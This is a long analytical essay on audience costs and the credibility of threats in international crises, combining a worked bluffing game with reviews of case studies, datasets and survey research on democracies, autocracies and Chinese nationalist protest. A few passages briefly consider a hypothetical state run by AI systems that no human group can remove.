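A resolved challenger always makes the threat, because it can fight and get a payoff of 2 even if the target resists. An unresolved challenger's choice depends on the audience cost.

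When the audience cost is 0, an unresolved challenger loses nothing by bluffing, so it threatens too and backs down if the target resists. Since every challenger threatens, the target still thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it faces a resolved one. Resisting is worth 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 10 = 5.5 to the target and conceding is worth 0, so it always resists. No threat wins a concession, and the 30 per cent of challengers who are resolved go to war.

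A threat would have to raise the target's estimate of q, the chance that the challenger is resolved, a good deal to make the target concede. The target is indifferent when −5q + 10(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 2/3.

With an audience cost of 2, an unresolved challenger would still back down, since losing 2 is better than losing 4. If all unresolved challengers bluffed, the target would always resist and each bluffer would lose 2, so they would stop. If none of them bluffed, the target would believe every threat and concede, so bluffing would pay off. In equilibrium, therefore, unresolved challengers bluff only some fraction b of the time, and the target concedes some fraction r of the time.

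The target is willing to do either only if a threat makes it exactly two-thirds sure of facing a resolved challenger:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b) = 2/3, so b = 3/14.

An unresolved challenger is willing to bluff or stay quiet only if a bluff is worth nothing on average:

10r − 2(1 − r) = 0, so r = 1/6.

In 100 disputes, then, there are 45 threats, of which 30 are from resolved challengers and 15 are bluffs. The target gives in to one threat in six, so five resolved challengers get the prize without fighting and the other 25 go to war. The risk of war has therefore fallen from 30 to 25 per cent.

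This is the informing effect. The audience cost deters most bluffers, so the target now learns something from a threat, but it does not change what any challenger does when the target resists. The effect is fairly modest here. Raising the cost from 2 to 3 raises r to 3/13, and war falls only to about 23 per cent. Bluffing does not fall, because b depends only on the target's payoffs and the share of resolved challengers.

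With an **audience cost of 5**, an unresolved challenger would now lose 5 by backing down and only 4 by fighting, so it would fight. The target knows that resisting any threat means war, which would cost it 5, so it always concedes. Every challenger makes the threat and gets the prize without a war.

This is the binding effect, and it involves no information. After a threat, the target still thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the challenger wanted to fight, but this no longer matters, because the audience has given challengers that did not want to fight a reason to do so. The resulting peace also leaves the target worse off. Its average payoff is 5.5 when the audience cost is 0 or 2, and 0 when the audience cost is 5.

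The peace also depends on every target preferring to concede. Suppose one target in ten would rather fight than give up the prize. With an audience cost of 5, an unresolved challenger still makes threats, because each is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 8.6 to it. War now breaks out in 10 per cent of disputes, and in 70 per cent of these wars the challenger did not want to fight.

### Tying hands or sinking costs

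Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compared two ways leaders can make their threats credible. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty, such as audience costs, that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which they incur whatever happens later. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they suffer no penalty if the threat works or if they carry it out. But this also raises the risk of war, since a leader with tied hands may have to fight when the threat fails. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* has since proposed further kinds of costly signal.

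Leaders never bluff in Fearon's 1997 model because they can make the signal as large as they need to, whereas unresolved challengers in the one-threat game bluff when the cost is 2. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when leaders cannot make the signal that large. The roles are reversed in their model. A defender who already holds something signals that it would fight to keep it, and a challenger then decides whether to attack.

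In one numerical illustration, the object is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. Forty per cent of challengers would stay away if they were certain the defender would fight, and the other 60 per cent would attack anyway. An unresolved defender who passed for a resolved one would gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so a resolved defender has to spend at least 0.32 on mobilisation to rule out imitators. An audience cost has to be larger to rule them out, because an imitator would incur it only in the 60 per cent of cases where an attack came. It must be at least 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53. Nobody ever incurs this cost, because the resolved defender fights if attacked and the unresolved one never makes the threat.

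Their second illustration shows Fearon's warning about war. Two-thirds of challengers would now stay away from a defender who was certain to fight. Imitating a resolved defender is so attractive that it would take an audience cost of 1.6 to discourage it. But war would leave the unresolved defender only 1.02 worse off than giving in quietly, so it would fight with any audience cost above 1.02. It willingly commits to this because the commitment keeps most challengers away. Both kinds of defender then fight the remaining third of challengers. If 30 per cent of defenders are resolved, war follows in 33 per cent of cases. With sunk costs, only the resolved defenders would fight, and war would follow in 10 per cent of cases.

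Audience costs that are too small also lead to more war than sunk costs in this model, because defenders can still bluff. A challenger who suspects a bluff attacks, and sometimes the defender meant the threat. Raising a small audience cost can even make the defender worse off on average. If the cost is still too small to stop anyone bluffing, the increase only makes unresolved defenders suffer more when they are caught. The case for tying hands therefore depends on whether leaders can create large audience costs, and Sawada and colleagues think there is little evidence that they usually can.

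Sunk costs also have a limit, as the one-threat game shows. A concession is worth 10 to the unresolved challenger, who would otherwise get nothing, but only 8 to the resolved one, who could have got 2 by fighting. The unresolved challenger would therefore be willing to spend at least as much on being believed as the resolved one, so mobilising troops would not show that a challenger was resolved. Sunk costs can separate the two only when the resolved state has more to gain from a concession, as it does in Sawada and colleagues' model because it values the object more. A state that could no longer tie its hands could therefore not always make its threats credible by spending money instead.

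### What an opposition party reveals

A leader's political opponents can also make a threat more believable. *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) models a crisis between two states, one of which has a government and an opposition party. Both parties publicly say whether they support using force, the rival state considers both statements, and voters later judge the parties by the outcome.

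The opposition wants to win the next election, so it has little reason to help the government bluff. If the government is going to back down, or to fight a war that goes badly, the opposition gains by having objected. If the threat is likely to succeed, the opposition would look foolish for objecting, so it does better to support the threat. Its support is therefore more credible to a foreign government than the leader's word, and its dissent warns that the leader may not follow through. Schultz concluded that the presence of an opposition makes war less likely because it helps to reveal what the government really wants.

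In the one-threat game, an opposition that exposes enough bluffs can make threats credible even when the audience cost is 0 and leaders are not punished for backing down. At that audience cost, all unresolved challengers bluff. Suppose the opposition supports every sincere threat but only some of the bluffs. The target will concede to a threat that both parties support if it is more than two-thirds sure that the threat is sincere. By the same algebra as before, this requires the opposition to support fewer than 3 bluffs in 14. If it exposes the rest, resolved challengers always get their concession and there are no wars.

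In his later book, *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, Schultz argues that democracies behave distinctively in crises because their parties compete in public. Ramsay reaches a similar result with a different model in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, which opens with the Labour Party's speeches during the Suez Crisis of 1956. He argues that the public contest for office makes the opposition's message credible.

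Unlike Fearon's mechanism, this one works only if the opposition knows more than foreigners do about whether the government is serious, and if voters reward the opposition for having been right. The first condition may not hold if ministers keep their plans secret. If the opposition expected to gain by looking patriotic whatever happened, it would support every threat, and foreigners would learn nothing from its support.

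Schultz assumed that the opposition could not itself prevent a war. In *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, Shea, Teo and Levy (2014) instead gave the opposition control over some of the resources the government needs to fight. A foreign government that hears the opposition object then has two reasons to doubt the threat. The leader may be bluffing, or he may be sincere but unable to get those resources. Shea, Teo and Levy apply their model to the Quasi-War of 1798, an undeclared naval conflict between the United States and France.

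### What the audience and the rival have to do

So far the audience cost has been an assumed number. Schultz asked in 1999 why voters would punish a leader whose bluff had failed, given that bluffing is sometimes the best policy. Fearon had suggested that if voters could write a contract for the person who runs their foreign policy, they would want it to penalise escalating a crisis and then backing down.

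Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, worked out what such a contract would contain. In their model, a leader decides whether to demand more from a foreign state, which then offers a settlement or goes to war. The leader knows more than the citizens do about the chances of winning, and may lose less from the fighting. Citizens care only about how much their country ends up with and what they would lose in a war, not about consistency for its own sake. Even so, under the rule that serves them best, a leader who starts a crisis and backs down is always less likely to stay in office than one who leaves the status quo alone. The threat of dismissal keeps leaders from starting crises when their prospects are poor.

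Citizens should also punish backing down more than fighting if a war would do a lot of harm to the two countries combined, because this improves the leader's bargaining position and the result is peace. If the combined harm would be small, they should treat a leader more kindly for settling than for fighting, to make him less willing to fight when they would bear the harm.

This distinction matters for the one-threat game, where a single number, a, both discouraged bluffs and bound the leader to fight. Backing down must leave a leader worse off than never having made the threat if bluffs are to be discouraged, and worse off than going to war if he is to be bound to fight. Ashworth and Ramsay's result therefore gives the informing effect a firmer basis than the binding effect. But the result concerns the rule citizens would want to commit themselves to in advance. Once a crisis is over, real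 voters might see no point in dismissing a leader who has just kept them out of a war, and researchers have turned to survey experiments to test this.

An audience also has to know what happened. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, derives audience costs from citizens' ability to punish a leader for a policy they would have rejected if they had known as much as the leader. They have to get that knowledge from politicians, who have their own motives, or from news media that may be inaccurate or biased.

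Finally, the target has to see that the audience exists and can act, because an audience it fails to notice can make war more likely than no audience would. Suppose the audience cost is really 5 but the target believes it is 0 and so resists every threat. An unresolved challenger who had counted on a concession then has to fight, since backing down would be even worse. If every unresolved challenger made this mistake, every dispute would end in war, compared with 30 per cent when there is no audience cost.

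The opposite mistake benefits the challenger. If the audience cost is 0 but the target believes it is 5, the target concedes to every threat. A state whose public had lost the power to punish anyone would therefore gain by continuing to hold elections.

### A state with no audience

By inference from these models, the audience cost is 0 if AI systems make the decisions and no human group can remove them (case 3). An opposition party could not make threats credible in the way Schultz describes, because it would have no office to win by exposing a bluff. In the other two cases, the cost could be above 0 if voters, or the few colleagues who could still depose a ruler, would punish a failed bluff.

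A state with an audience cost of 0 can still win concessions. The target in the example resists because it starts out thinking that only 30 per cent of challengers are resolved. If it had started out thinking that more than two-thirds were, it would have conceded at any audience cost, including 0. But the state can't change the target's mind by making a threat. The target acts on what it already believed, perhaps from the state's past behaviour or from what it knows about how the AI systems work.

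If that belief is too low, a resolved state can correct it in this game only by fighting. The state then gets 2 and its rival gets −5, whereas a concession would have given the state 10 and the rival 0.

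## The view that audience costs seldom matter in real crises

Fearon's model assumes that leaders suffer at home for backing down, so it cannot show how large the penalty is or whether foreign governments think about it. Several scholars have searched the diplomatic record for evidence of audience costs and found very little.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 and concluded that audience costs have at most a very small effect. Under their strict definition, voters who punish a leader for a weak policy impose an audience cost only if they would have punished him less had he never made the threat. Much of the dispute depends on this distinction between punishment for the policy and punishment for the empty threat.

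### Why the mechanism may be rare

Snyder and Borghard give four reasons, the first of which is that leaders hardly ever use threats to commit themselves. In a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no leader who used a threat to commit himself to a fight he was not already committed to. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always decided to fight, and some of them wanted an excuse to attack. The others kept their threats vague. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left voters nothing definite to hold it to. A vague threat lets a leader see how the rival reacts before deciding what to do. It also lets him back down later by saying that the rival did something other than what he had warned against, or that a boycott was the response he had in mind.

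The public cares more about what a policy does than about whether it matches the leader's words. People who never wanted a war are relieved when he drops the threat. People who wanted one are angry, but they would have been angry even if he had never made the threat. The clearest proof of an audience cost would be a public that opposed using force but punished its leader for not carrying out his threat to use it. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear case of this.

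Skeptics accept that people care about national honour, but think this concern depends little on whether a leader has made a threat. Thomas Schelling observed that someone who is publicly invited to play chicken and declines has already played. On this view, a foreign insult puts a leader's reputation at risk whether or not he responds with an ultimatum.

Their last reason is that the target may misread the other side's domestic politics. Audience costs can sway a foreign government only if it studies those politics and concludes that retreating would do the other side's leader too much political harm. Psychologists have found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character instead of the pressures on it. Some scholars think Mao Zedong made this mistake in 1959, when he took criticism of China in the Indian press as a sign that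 India's government was backing rebels in Tibet.

Fearon's theory is damaged more if targets do not notice audience costs than if leaders avoid clear threats. When leaders avoid clear threats, audience costs seldom arise, but they could still work when a leader does make one. If the target does not notice them, a leader gains nothing by making it harder for himself to back down.

### Suez, 1956

Snyder and Borghard looked for cases that ought to favour the theory, and the clearest ultimatum they found came from Britain and France. On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had controlled until then. Prime Minister Anthony Eden and his French counterpart, Guy Mollet, decided to retake it, by force if necessary. France secretly invited Israel to invade Egypt's Sinai Peninsula, which would give Britain and France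 a pretext to seize the canal.

Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October. Britain and France then gave both sides twelve hours to pull back ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and several days later troops took a small area at the canal's northern end. The United States threatened to cut Britain off from dollars when the pound was already weak. On 6 November the allies declared a ceasefire and began to withdraw without regaining the canal.

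Gallup asked the British public about all this as it happened.

| Date in 1956 | Proposition | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Britain should send an ultimatum backed by troops | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Military action was right | 37% | 44% |
| December | Military action was right | 49% | 36% |
| December | Accepting the ceasefire was right | 53% | 34% |

The Suez crisis suggests that voters do not punish empty threats as such. Just after the ceasefire, 53 per cent of British respondents said they agreed with Eden's handling of the crisis. He resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, although some hawkish colleagues may have encouraged him to go, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. The Labour opposition attacked him for using force, not for stopping. Fifteen Conservatives abstained in a confidence vote, but they had wanted a harder line from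 the beginning. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29 per cent in July 1956 to 39 per cent in March 1957.

Nasser does not seem to have thought about audience costs either. His adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser saw film of a huge anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square and dropped a plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Snyder and Borghard see this as evidence for Schultz's theory, in which an opposition's dissent weakens a threat, and against Fearon's, because Eden's accountability to the public made him less believable.

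Suez is better evidence about punishment than about credibility. The ultimatum was cover for an attack the allies had already planned, so it was hardly a bluff to frighten Nasser into giving way. Eden also carried out the attack, then stopped under heavy American pressure. Snyder and Borghard reply that a token use of force should expose a leader to more punishment, and that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had carried out the threat. But voters may be more forgiving of a leader whose ally forces him to stop than of one who loses his nerve.

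### When the public is already angry

President Carter seems at first to have incurred an audience cost. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held its staff hostage. In April 1980, Carter said that if sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was some sort of military action. A rescue mission failed a week later, he took no further military action, and in November he lost the presidential election.

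But the public had turned against Carter's policy before he made that threat. Earlier in April, 77 per cent had told pollsters that it was a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum within the first 72 hours. These people blamed him for threatening too late. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions fell short of his threats, though they admit that no pollster asked exactly that question. Only 8 per cent of voters said the hostages were the main influence on their vote.

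The Cuban missile crisis comes closer to the theory. On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that it had, he told his advisers he should have said that America did not care, because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. He and his brother Robert later agreed that Congress would have impeached him if he had not acted. But 70 per cent of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before they heard about the missiles, and Kennedy had issued the warning partly to satisfy such people. There is also little sign that Kennedy's domestic troubles influenced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who sent the missiles even though his foreign minister had told him they would cause a political explosion in the United States.

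India's border dispute with China is another possible example of audience costs. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his correspondence with Beijing in 1959, and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that the resulting anger eventually trapped him into war. Snyder and Borghard answer that Nehru wanted a hard line anyway. He ordered troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down, and both he and the public expected India to win. China attacked in October 1962.

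In each of these crises, much of the public objected to the substance of a concession, so it is hard to tell anger at a broken threat from anger at a weak policy. Snyder and Borghard treat this as a reason to doubt audience costs, but the same people could have been angry about both. Voters' motives may also matter little to a foreign government, since a leader whose voters would punish a retreat has a reason to stand firm either way. The sceptics' evidence does more damage to the idea that a leader can create this pressure just by speaking.

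### A dozen great-power crises

In *Audience Costs* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg did a similar search of about a dozen crises between great powers. He asked whether leaders made public threats to tie their own hands, whether rivals concluded that those leaders could no longer retreat, and whether this helped decide the outcome. He found no crisis in which the mechanism played a significant part. Leaders preferred to keep their freedom of action, rivals paid little attention to public commitments, and other factors explained the results better.

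Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, disputes how Trachtenberg reads several of these crises. In 1878 Britain threatened war to make Russia moderate its demands in the Balkans. Trachtenberg argues that the British government went public to show that it would fight, not to restrict its own choices, and that Russia did not doubt that it would fight. Slantchev replies that Russia still had to learn how much it must concede to avoid a war, and could learn this only from a credible signal. Trachtenberg also cites the Russian ambassador, who advised his government not to be provoked by Britain's warlike mood. Slantchev points out that this advice shows neither that British opinion left room for compromise nor what the government in St Petersburg believed.

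In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over the upper Nile, Trachtenberg and Slantchev agree that Prime Minister Salisbury went public to reassure an angry country that he was conceding nothing. Slantchev stresses that this left him unable to make even small concessions. Snyder and Borghard think the publicity was redundant because the public and several ministers had already demanded firmness. Trachtenberg's own account of the Moroccan crisis of 1911 contains a clearer case of a public punishing its government. Germany's foreign minister, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted what many Germans saw as a humiliating defeat.

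Slantchev also finds a contradiction in the argument. If leaders keep their threats vague to avoid tying their hands, they must expect to suffer for backing down from clear ones. But if rivals ignore public threats because the threats don't commit leaders to anything, leaders have no reason to avoid making them.

He is only partly right. Leaders have other reasons to be vague, as he acknowledges, since a clear threat may provoke the rival or make it harder for the rival to concede. Vagueness is therefore weak evidence that leaders fear a penalty at home unless other evidence supports it. There is such evidence in Kennedy's case, because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called the missiles a domestic political problem and noted that the administration had promised only to act, without saying how. Both of Trachtenberg's claims could also be true, if leaders fear a real penalty that foreigners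 fail to notice.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the sceptics' doubts about the theory but are not persuaded by their evidence. They point out that audience costs are a mechanism, not just an effect such as a higher rate of successful threats. Case histories can be good at uncovering mechanisms, but Gartzke and Lupu think that tracing a crisis step by step works much less well for this one than Trachtenberg supposes. Part of the difficulty may be that a minister who takes the public's anger for granted might never mention it in writing, and few governments record their private meetings as Kennedy's did.

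### Do democracies make more effective threats?

Comparing many disputes avoids relying on a few well-documented ones. Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) reported that states were less likely to respond with force when a democracy started a dispute. Christopher Gelpi and Michael Griesdorf, in *Winners or Losers?* (2001), examined crises from 1918 to 1994 and found that democracies tended to win. Both results seemed to support Fearon's suggestion that democratic leaders make more credible threats.

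Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that the standard datasets cannot test this. Schultz had used the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) data, which list occasions when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Many of these involve no threat of the kind Fearon's theory is about. Suppose a patrol boat seizes a foreign trawler and the trawler's government sends no ships in reply. A researcher who treats the lack of a military response as success would count this as a successful threat, even though nobody made a threat.

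Winning a crisis is also a poor measure of whether a threat worked. The United States won in 1991, but its threat failed, because Saddam Hussein ignored American demands to leave Kuwait and a coalition had to drive his army out.

Downes and Sechser used a new dataset of more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, a government demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force if the target refused. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied without a major fight, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

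This is the sceptics' strongest statistical evidence, but it concerns democracy more directly than audience costs, and Fearon linked the two only as a working hypothesis. Success rates can also mislead, because a government whose threats foreigners believe may demand more, and targets are more likely to refuse large demands. The dataset leaves out threats meant to stop a rival from doing something new. In the hostage crisis, Carter's threats failed to free the captives, but his warnings against harming them or putting them on trial seem to have worked. Gary Sick, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff, thought Iran's leaders found those warnings credible.

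Corrections to the MID data have further weakened the earlier findings. Douglas Gibler, Steven Miller and Erin Little spent five years checking the dataset against historical sources. In 2016 they recommended dropping 251 disputes, more than a tenth of the total, because they could find no military incident or because the dispute was already included under another entry. With their corrections, democracies no longer differed from other states in how often their targets responded with force.

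Critics accepted about 76 per cent of the recommended deletions and mergers in *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), but questioned some of the overturned findings. In a further reply, *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset*, they argued that the changes made little difference to the main results of two studies they re-ran.

Better coding may not make this kind of test reliable. Miller warns users of his conflict-data software that a dispute recorded as having no military response may well have had one, since states under attack routinely fight back. He thinks it is risky to test audience costs with this measure. Gibler and Miller (2023) have since released their own dataset of confrontations from 1816 to 2014. If Miller is right, Schultz's positive result and the finding of no difference in the corrected data are both weak evidence. Downes and Sechser's result holds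 up better because it does not depend on this measure.

### Punishments that never happen

Schultz had raised a more basic difficulty, known as the selection problem, in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). Leaders who expect punishment avoid the acts that would bring it, so the larger the audience cost, the less often anyone observes it.

The one-threat game shows that counting unpunished retreats can badly understate how much audience costs matter. When the audience cost is 0, 70 of every 100 challengers bluff and then back down unpunished. When the cost is 2, between 12 and 13 back down and are punished. When the cost is 5, nobody backs down. A historian who studied 100 disputes of each kind would find that about 85 per cent of retreats went unpunished, although leaders in two of the three groups would have been punished for backing down.

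Snyder and Borghard answer first that the theory needs leaders to run a risk of punishment, so without that risk there can be no effect. This is not true in the game, where a cost of 5 settles every dispute although no leader ever incurs it. They also point out that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can see what happens next. This is a better answer, but leaders who retreat may be unusually secure in office or have unusually good excuses, in which case their light punishment would be a poor guide to what others would have suffered.

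Defenders of the theory cannot treat the absence of punishments as evidence for it either. They can fairly say that if bluffing carried no penalty, public bluffs would be common, whereas Snyder and Diesing found that pure bluffs were extremely rare. Something deters leaders from bluffing, but it could be fear of voters, concern for their reputation abroad, or the danger of provoking a war they do not want. Statistical models such as the one in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates each country's audience costs without using democracy as a stand-in, try to avoid this problem.

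Two of the sceptical claims hold up fairly well. There is no good evidence that democracies make more effective threats, and leaders rarely use public threats to bind themselves to a fight they would otherwise avoid. The claim that voters do not mind broken threats is shakier. It depends on a handful of crises with mixed motives, and survey experiments have found that people do disapprove of broken threats. Whether rivals take notice remains open. Nasser and Khrushchev seem not to have reasoned as Fearon's theory requires, but two leaders are a small sample.

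### If audience costs did little

The sceptics studied human governments, so applying their findings to an AI-run state is inference. If they are right, AI systems that no human group could remove (case 3) would lack a way of making threats credible that human leaders seldom use. Rivals would still judge the state's threats by whether it had the forces to carry them out and whether it cared enough about the issue to go to war.

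American policy towards Haiti in 1994 suggests that a threat can work without audience costs. President Clinton threatened to invade and sent a fleet, although only 31 per cent of Americans supported intervention and he had recently abandoned a mission in Somalia after light casualties. Haiti's rulers still gave in. Voters were more likely to punish Clinton for invading than for backing down, so audience costs can hardly explain his success. A state with no voters could have made the same threat with the same ships. A rival that already thought of foreign governments as single actors would not need to reason differently about such a state.

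However, if public opinion no longer affected what a state did, a rival could still count the state's ships but might find its interests harder to judge. Polls, rallies and speeches in parliament help foreigners see what a country cares about, even if nobody at home punishes broken threats. Nasser, for example, learned something about Britain from the rally in Trafalgar Square.

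## The view that elites or protesters can replace voters

An audience can consist of people other than voters. Fearon counted kings, rival ministers and politburos among the audiences leaders have faced, but many later scholars assumed that dictators answer to nobody. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) replied that few dictators are as secure as Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong Il were. She argued that most need the support of party officials, officers or relatives, who can punish a failed bluff much as voters can. If she is right, an AI-run state that had lost its voters could still have an audience, provided some other group could punish a failed bluff.

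### What a small audience needs

Weeks sets three conditions. Members of the audience must be able to act together against the leader and have a reason to do so. They must think worse of a leader who makes a threat and backs down than of one who never made the threat. And foreign governments must be able to see that the audience could punish the leader.

Acting together is hard in a dictatorship because a plotter whom nobody joins is in great danger. Suppose an official would gain 10 from a successful plot and lose 40, perhaps his life, in a failed one. He should join only if he is more than 80 per cent sure of success, and success depends on how many others join. If he would lose only 10, perhaps his job, he needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. Officials could reassure each other by talking, but a leader who controls the secret police can find out who talked.

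Nikita Khrushchev, unlike Stalin, lacked that control. The men who removed him in 1964 waited until they were certain of the KGB, the secret police, and of majorities in the party's ruling bodies, and he had no police force of his own to warn him. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterward, so they had little to fear from his fall. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, by contrast, raised many of his ministers from obscurity, and they stood to lose everything if he fell.

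Weeks says less about the second condition. She sees no clear reason why a politburo would care less than voters do about the country's credibility or the leader's competence, but she does not test this.

Her third condition is fairly easy to meet. Foreigners need to know only that the officials could remove the leader, not what the officials think of a particular crisis. Past removals are good evidence that they could. Members of Argentina's military junta ousted three of the country's leaders between 1976 and 1983, and foreign newspapers explained how. The foreign press also reported that Kim Il Sung was the unchallenged ruler of North Korea, where he once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo.

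### Which autocrats' threats meet resistance

Weeks tested her argument on the Militarized Interstate Dispute data for 1946 to 1999. Like Schultz, she took a lower rate of military response as a sign that targets believed the challenger. She identified single-party, military and personalist regimes using the work of the political scientist Barbara Geddes. Geddes had sorted dictatorships with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security apparatus and whether the party controlled access to high office.

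The estimates below are for a dispute over a policy, with differences in power, distance and alliances held constant.

| Regime making the challenge | Who could remove the leader | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | Voters and legislators | About 27% |
| Single-party | Party officials | About 27% |
| Dynastic monarchy | The ruling family | About 27% |
| Mixed | Varies | About 27% |
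| Military | Fellow officers | About 37% |
| New democracy | Unclear, because nobody has tested the rules | 44% |
| Personalist | Nobody who could reliably organise | 48% |

The table leaves out some of her groups. Targets also resisted autocracies that had recently changed their system of government significantly more often than they resisted stable democracies. Kings who rule alone, such as the Shah of Iran, seemed to meet more resistance too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

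Weeks found that democracies' threats are no more credible than those of most kinds of autocracy. Earlier studies had found a democratic advantage because they lumped all autocracies together. Personalist regimes' threats have low credibility, even though these regimes are not much less democratic than other autocracies on the usual scale. The lack of a democratic advantage over single-party regimes is hard to explain with Schultz's theory, because these regimes usually ban the opposition parties whose support is supposed to make a threat believable.

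The estimates are less precise than they look in the table. The range of uncertainty for military regimes includes 27 per cent, so they might be as credible as democracies or considerably less so. Weeks's mixed category is a leftover group that includes apartheid South Africa, Iran after its revolution and Russia after the Soviet collapse. It accounts for 205 of her 1,582 disputes and had the lowest raw rate of resistance of any category, which is hard to attribute to elite audiences because its members have so little in common.

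A larger worry is Miller's warning that the measure itself is unreliable, which applies to Weeks as much as to Schultz. Downes and Sechser avoided this measure and found that democracies' threats succeed no more often than those of other states. Their finding fits half of Weeks's argument, but it does not show that party officials are the reason.

Targets may also resist personalist rulers because they expect these rulers to avoid war, perhaps to keep the army at home as protection against revolt. Weeks answers that such rulers are also less sensitive to casualties, which should make them more willing to fight. Both arguments are plausible, and we cannot tell from her data which effect is larger.

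Other scholars have questioned the categories. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) point out that "military rule" can mean rule by a group of officers or by one strongman whom other officers cannot restrain, which are opposite cases in Weeks's theory. Lai and Slater (2006), in *Institutions of the offensive*, think that scholars pay too much attention to how personal a dictator's rule is. They focus more on the institutions that keep the regime in power, and they expect military regimes to start more disputes because those regimes lack a ruling party to manage rivals and dissent.

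### The audience's taste for war

A group that can punish its leader may still want him to fight. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks turned from studying whose threats are believed to studying who starts military conflicts. She classified regimes by whether the leader faces an effective audience and whether the regime is civilian or military. Constrained civilian regimes, which she calls machines, were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Juntas also constrain their leaders, but the officers who do so are less sceptical of force than civilian officials are. In personalist regimes, nobody can reliably restrain or remove a belligerent leader, and those who reach the top tend to be more willing to use force.

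Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, report that earlier work with Geddes's data also found single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies, and personalist ones more prone to conflict. So it matters who replaces the voters. A ruler who answers to generals might make very believable threats and also find it easy to go to war.

### Crowds as an audience in China

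A dictator may also be able to use a crowd in place of voters. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that protests against a foreign country serve this purpose for the Chinese government. The protesters may turn on their own rulers, and breaking up the crowd is risky and costly. A government planning to concede would therefore rather not let people march. Allowing a protest is partly a sunk cost, because the danger begins as soon as the crowd gathers. It also ties the government's hands, because a concession would make the crowd angrier.

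Stopping a protest has the opposite meaning. ChinaFile's page on *Powerful Patriots*, Weiss's later book on 1978 to 2012, describes repression as a credible signal of reassurance. The government accepts some unpopularity at home to leave room for a deal.

Weiss compares two crises with the United States. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington said it was a mistake. The Chinese authorities let students march on the American embassy in Beijing and throw stones at it for days. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. The American plane landed on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members. This time the authorities prevented protests and released the crew after eleven days, once Washington had said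 it was "very sorry". Weiss finds that how China handled protest affected what the Americans believed about its resolve.

This is more direct evidence about a rival's beliefs than Weeks's statistics, but the two crises differed in other ways. The embassy bombing probably caused more anger than the collision, and the government may have allowed the 1999 marches because it was afraid to stop them. Foreigners could still learn something from that about how politically damaging a concession would be, but less about what the leaders wanted.

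The signal can also be hard to read from abroad. Wallace and Weiss counted 377 anti-Japanese protests in 208 of 287 Chinese cities, and argue that local officials' fears of unrest help explain where people marched. The absence of protests in a city may mean that Beijing wants a deal, or only that local officials fear unrest. *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs* (Krosin and Shaver, 2024) models an autocrat who uses the media to draw citizens into anti-foreign protests. In the model, larger protests are riskier signals because they are more likely to turn against the regime.

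### Do Chinese citizens mind a broken threat?

Survey experiments have tested Weeks's second condition on the Chinese public. Li and Chen (2021), in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults. According to the study's 2018 preprint, 3,261 of them read about an invented crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that China stayed out, and others read that it threatened to intervene, or went further, and then backed down. Li and Chen borrowed the design from an American experiment by Michael Tomz, so the two sets of results can be compared. The figures show how many percentage points higher disapproval was when the country backed down than when it stayed out.

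| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without losing soldiers | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and lost soldiers | 13 | 32 |

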